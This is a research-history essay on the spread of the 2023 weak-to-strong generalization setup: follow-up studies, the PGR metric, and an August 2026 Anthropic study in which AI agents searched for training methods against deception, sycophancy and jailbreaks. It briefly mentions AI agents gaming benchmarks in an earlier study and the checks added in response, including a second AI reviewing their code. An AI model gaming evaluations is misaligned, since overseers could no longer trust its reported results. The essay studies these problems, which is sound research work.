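The table below covers 13 follow-ups from 2024 to 2026 whose experiments are described in earlier sections. They include a replication, tests of the analogy, and work on theory, debate, multiple teachers, image and reasoning tasks, preference training and automated research. Because all of them build on the weak-to-strong problem, the table can show which parts of the 2023 experiment they kept, but not what share of alignment researchers took up the problem. An empty cell means that the item had no part in the findings described earlier, though the follow-up may have tested it on the side.

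| Follow-up | Teacher, student and ceiling | Main measure | Data shared with the 2023 paper | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | All three | PGR | All 22 language datasets | Default method |
| Charikar and colleagues | Teacher and student | Gain and misfit | | |
| Guo and colleagues | All three | Accuracy | ImageNet | Baseline and starting point |
| Liu and Alahi | All three, with several teachers | PGR | ImageNet | |
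| *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* | All three | Accuracy | | |
| *Super(ficial)-alignment* | All three | Deception score | | |
| *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | All three | PGR | Three language datasets | |
| Jeon and colleagues | All three | PGR | ImageNet | Baseline |
| Yuan and colleagues | All three, with a ceiling from reinforcement learning | PGR under another name | | |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | All three | PGR | Three language datasets | Baseline |
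| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Teacher and student | Win rate | | Baseline, adapted to text |
| Yao and colleagues, on pretraining | All three, in the theory | Accuracy | | |
| Wen and colleagues | All three | PGR | | |

Eleven of the 13 later papers have a teacher, a student and a ceiling. Seven use the formula for performance gap recovered (PGR), including one by Yuan and colleagues that renames it. Six share a dataset with the 2023 paper, but for three of these it is ImageNet, which the 2023 paper used only in its appendix. Five use the confidence loss, usually as a baseline.

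Some papers dropped PGR because it didn't suit their question. A theory about squared error needs a measure of error, and open-ended requests have no correct answers to train a ceiling model on. Other papers found the ratio uninformative. The three roles are easier to adapt, because a new task changes only what the teacher writes and how the student is graded.

The low reuse of data is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI kept its ChatGPT preference data and GPT-4 base models private, so nobody else could reuse them. Outsiders could have used the 22 public language datasets, but only EleutherAI used them all.

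None of the 13 later studies needs the original PGR values to calculate its own results. EleutherAI compared its findings with a point on OpenAI's graph, and Jeon and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test and got a higher figure, but each group measured its own teachers and students. If OpenAI's figure of nearly 80% for the confidence loss turned out to be wrong, EleutherAI would have to revise its comparison but not its own measurements.

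Many follow-ups keep OpenAI's qualitative finding that strong pretrained models consistently outperform their weak supervisors. Yao and colleagues quote it at the start of their paper, and Charikar and colleagues begin with it and set out to explain it. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* depends less on this finding, because it starts from the question of whether people can align a model more capable than themselves without making the model less capable.

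### The August 2026 sequel

Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, published in August 2026, looks like another descendant. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). They scored each method on several benchmarks by the fraction of a gap that it closed:

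closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

This has the same form as PGR, but zero on the scale is the model's score before training, and one is a perfect score on the benchmark. If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, it has closed 75% of the gap. The study has no weak supervisor and no ceiling model.

Changing the baseline fixes one flaw of PGR, because any model that training makes worse now gets a negative score. But a perfect benchmark score is a less informative upper end, because nobody knows whether the model could reach it.

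The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap they closed on three to five benchmarks. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, and a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also found that methods developed on one benchmark did not generalize.

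These choices respond to the gaming in Anthropic's April study more than to anything in the 2023 paper. The agents now had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test examples. A second AI system read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied from a stronger model. For each of the ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

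For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic says it has not tested whether the improvements last when a model is later trained extensively on other tasks.

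The August study therefore takes its agents and much of its procedure from the April one. The gap fraction alone would be weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, since the formula is common. The stronger link is that Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote the 2023 paper and both Anthropic studies.

### Why the setup spread

OpenAI promoted the work heavily. Burns previewed it at a conference before publication, and he and Pavel Izmailov later presented it at OpenAI's *Virtual Event*. The results involved GPT-4, then the company's best-known model. A university group with the same idea and small open models would surely have reached fewer people. Nobody can measure how much of the interest came from the company's name, because no comparable paper from a less famous group appeared at the same time.

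Burns and colleagues also announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, with a particular interest in weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million and a one-year, $150,000 fellowship for graduate students. Applicants didn't need previous experience in alignment. In the talk, Burns had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but OpenAI moved that money into the grants.

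At those sizes, $10 million pays for between five and a hundred grants, while Yao and colleagues list only about 30 follow-ups. But the program covered alignment of superhuman AI in general, and it is unclear how many of the follow-ups it funded. The money may have helped the field grow, but it doesn't explain how quickly the first follow-ups appeared. Sang and colleagues published their debate and ensemble experiments about two months after OpenAI's paper, probably too soon for a grant to have made much difference.

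The released code probably mattered less, because the procedure is simple enough for a group to write its own version, and the follow-ups on images, long reasoning and open-ended requests needed different code.

Low cost seems to be a better explanation. Burns and colleagues list it among the advantages of their setup, and later researchers took advantage of it by working with very small models. Bowman and colleagues had to hire and train people to answer 100 questions per task. A doctoral student could run several weak-to-strong experiments in the time it takes to organize one sandwiching study.

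Anthropic's interest came partly from researchers who had moved there from OpenAI. Leike and Kirchner already knew the problem from OpenAI and may have chosen it for the April study partly for that reason, though the problem was also easy to score automatically. University groups in several countries also took up the subject, which these moves don't explain.

The 2023 result probably attracted researchers because it was surprising. Charikar and colleagues call it "somewhat surprising", and much of the theory tries to explain how a student can outperform the teacher whose labels it was trained on. If OpenAI's students had only matched their teachers, there would have been little to explain. The result also gave researchers a reason to expect that better methods might work.

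But a surprising result doesn't explain why researchers kept using the setup when their own results were weak. Naive students recovered little on mathematics and did worse than their teachers on many corrupted images, and the confidence loss made little difference in EleutherAI's replication. In each case, researchers could still measure the shortfall by comparing the student with the teacher and the ceiling, so the experiment was worth running even when the student failed. The new measures and tasks in the table are also easier to explain if researchers valued the design, since a group that mainly wanted to build on OpenAI's figures would have stayed closer to OpenAI's data and methods.

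The most plausible explanation is that the 2023 paper's result drew researchers to the problem in 2024, and that its design made it easy for them to keep working on it. The evidence for the second claim is better, because each paper shows what the researchers reused, while their reasons for starting are mostly guesswork.

### A similar setup without OpenAI

Somebody would probably have run a similar experiment by 2026 if OpenAI had not. By the end of 2022, the sandwiching work had described using supervisors who know less than the model and comparing the results with those from better supervision. Bowman had suggested using a small model as the supervisor, and image-network researchers had trained larger student networks on labels from smaller teachers. The missing step was to finetune a pretrained language model on a weaker model's labels and withhold the correct ones. That takes some insight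 but no special equipment, and open models large enough for a basic version were already available.

One reason for doubt is that these ideas had been public for about a year when OpenAI published, and no other group had combined them in the same way. Distillation researchers wanted the most accurate student possible, so they had no reason to hide the correct labels from it. Researchers working on sandwiching were mostly interested in how a supervisor could question a model or get help from it. The experiment makes sense only to someone worried about supervising superhuman AI and willing to let the student learn without further help.

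A smaller first experiment might also have attracted less notice. OpenAI found the hopeful trend with student size on language tasks by testing a range of models that only a few companies had access to. A group with two open models and one preference dataset might have recovered 10% of the gap and concluded that the idea didn't work.

It was much less certain that researchers would share a standard than that someone would run the experiment. Several groups could easily have had the idea separately and chosen different measures. For example, the "recovery" measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use can give a very different figure from PGR for the same student. Without a well-known paper to define the teacher, student, ceiling and ratio, readers would have had to convert between measures to compare almost any two results.
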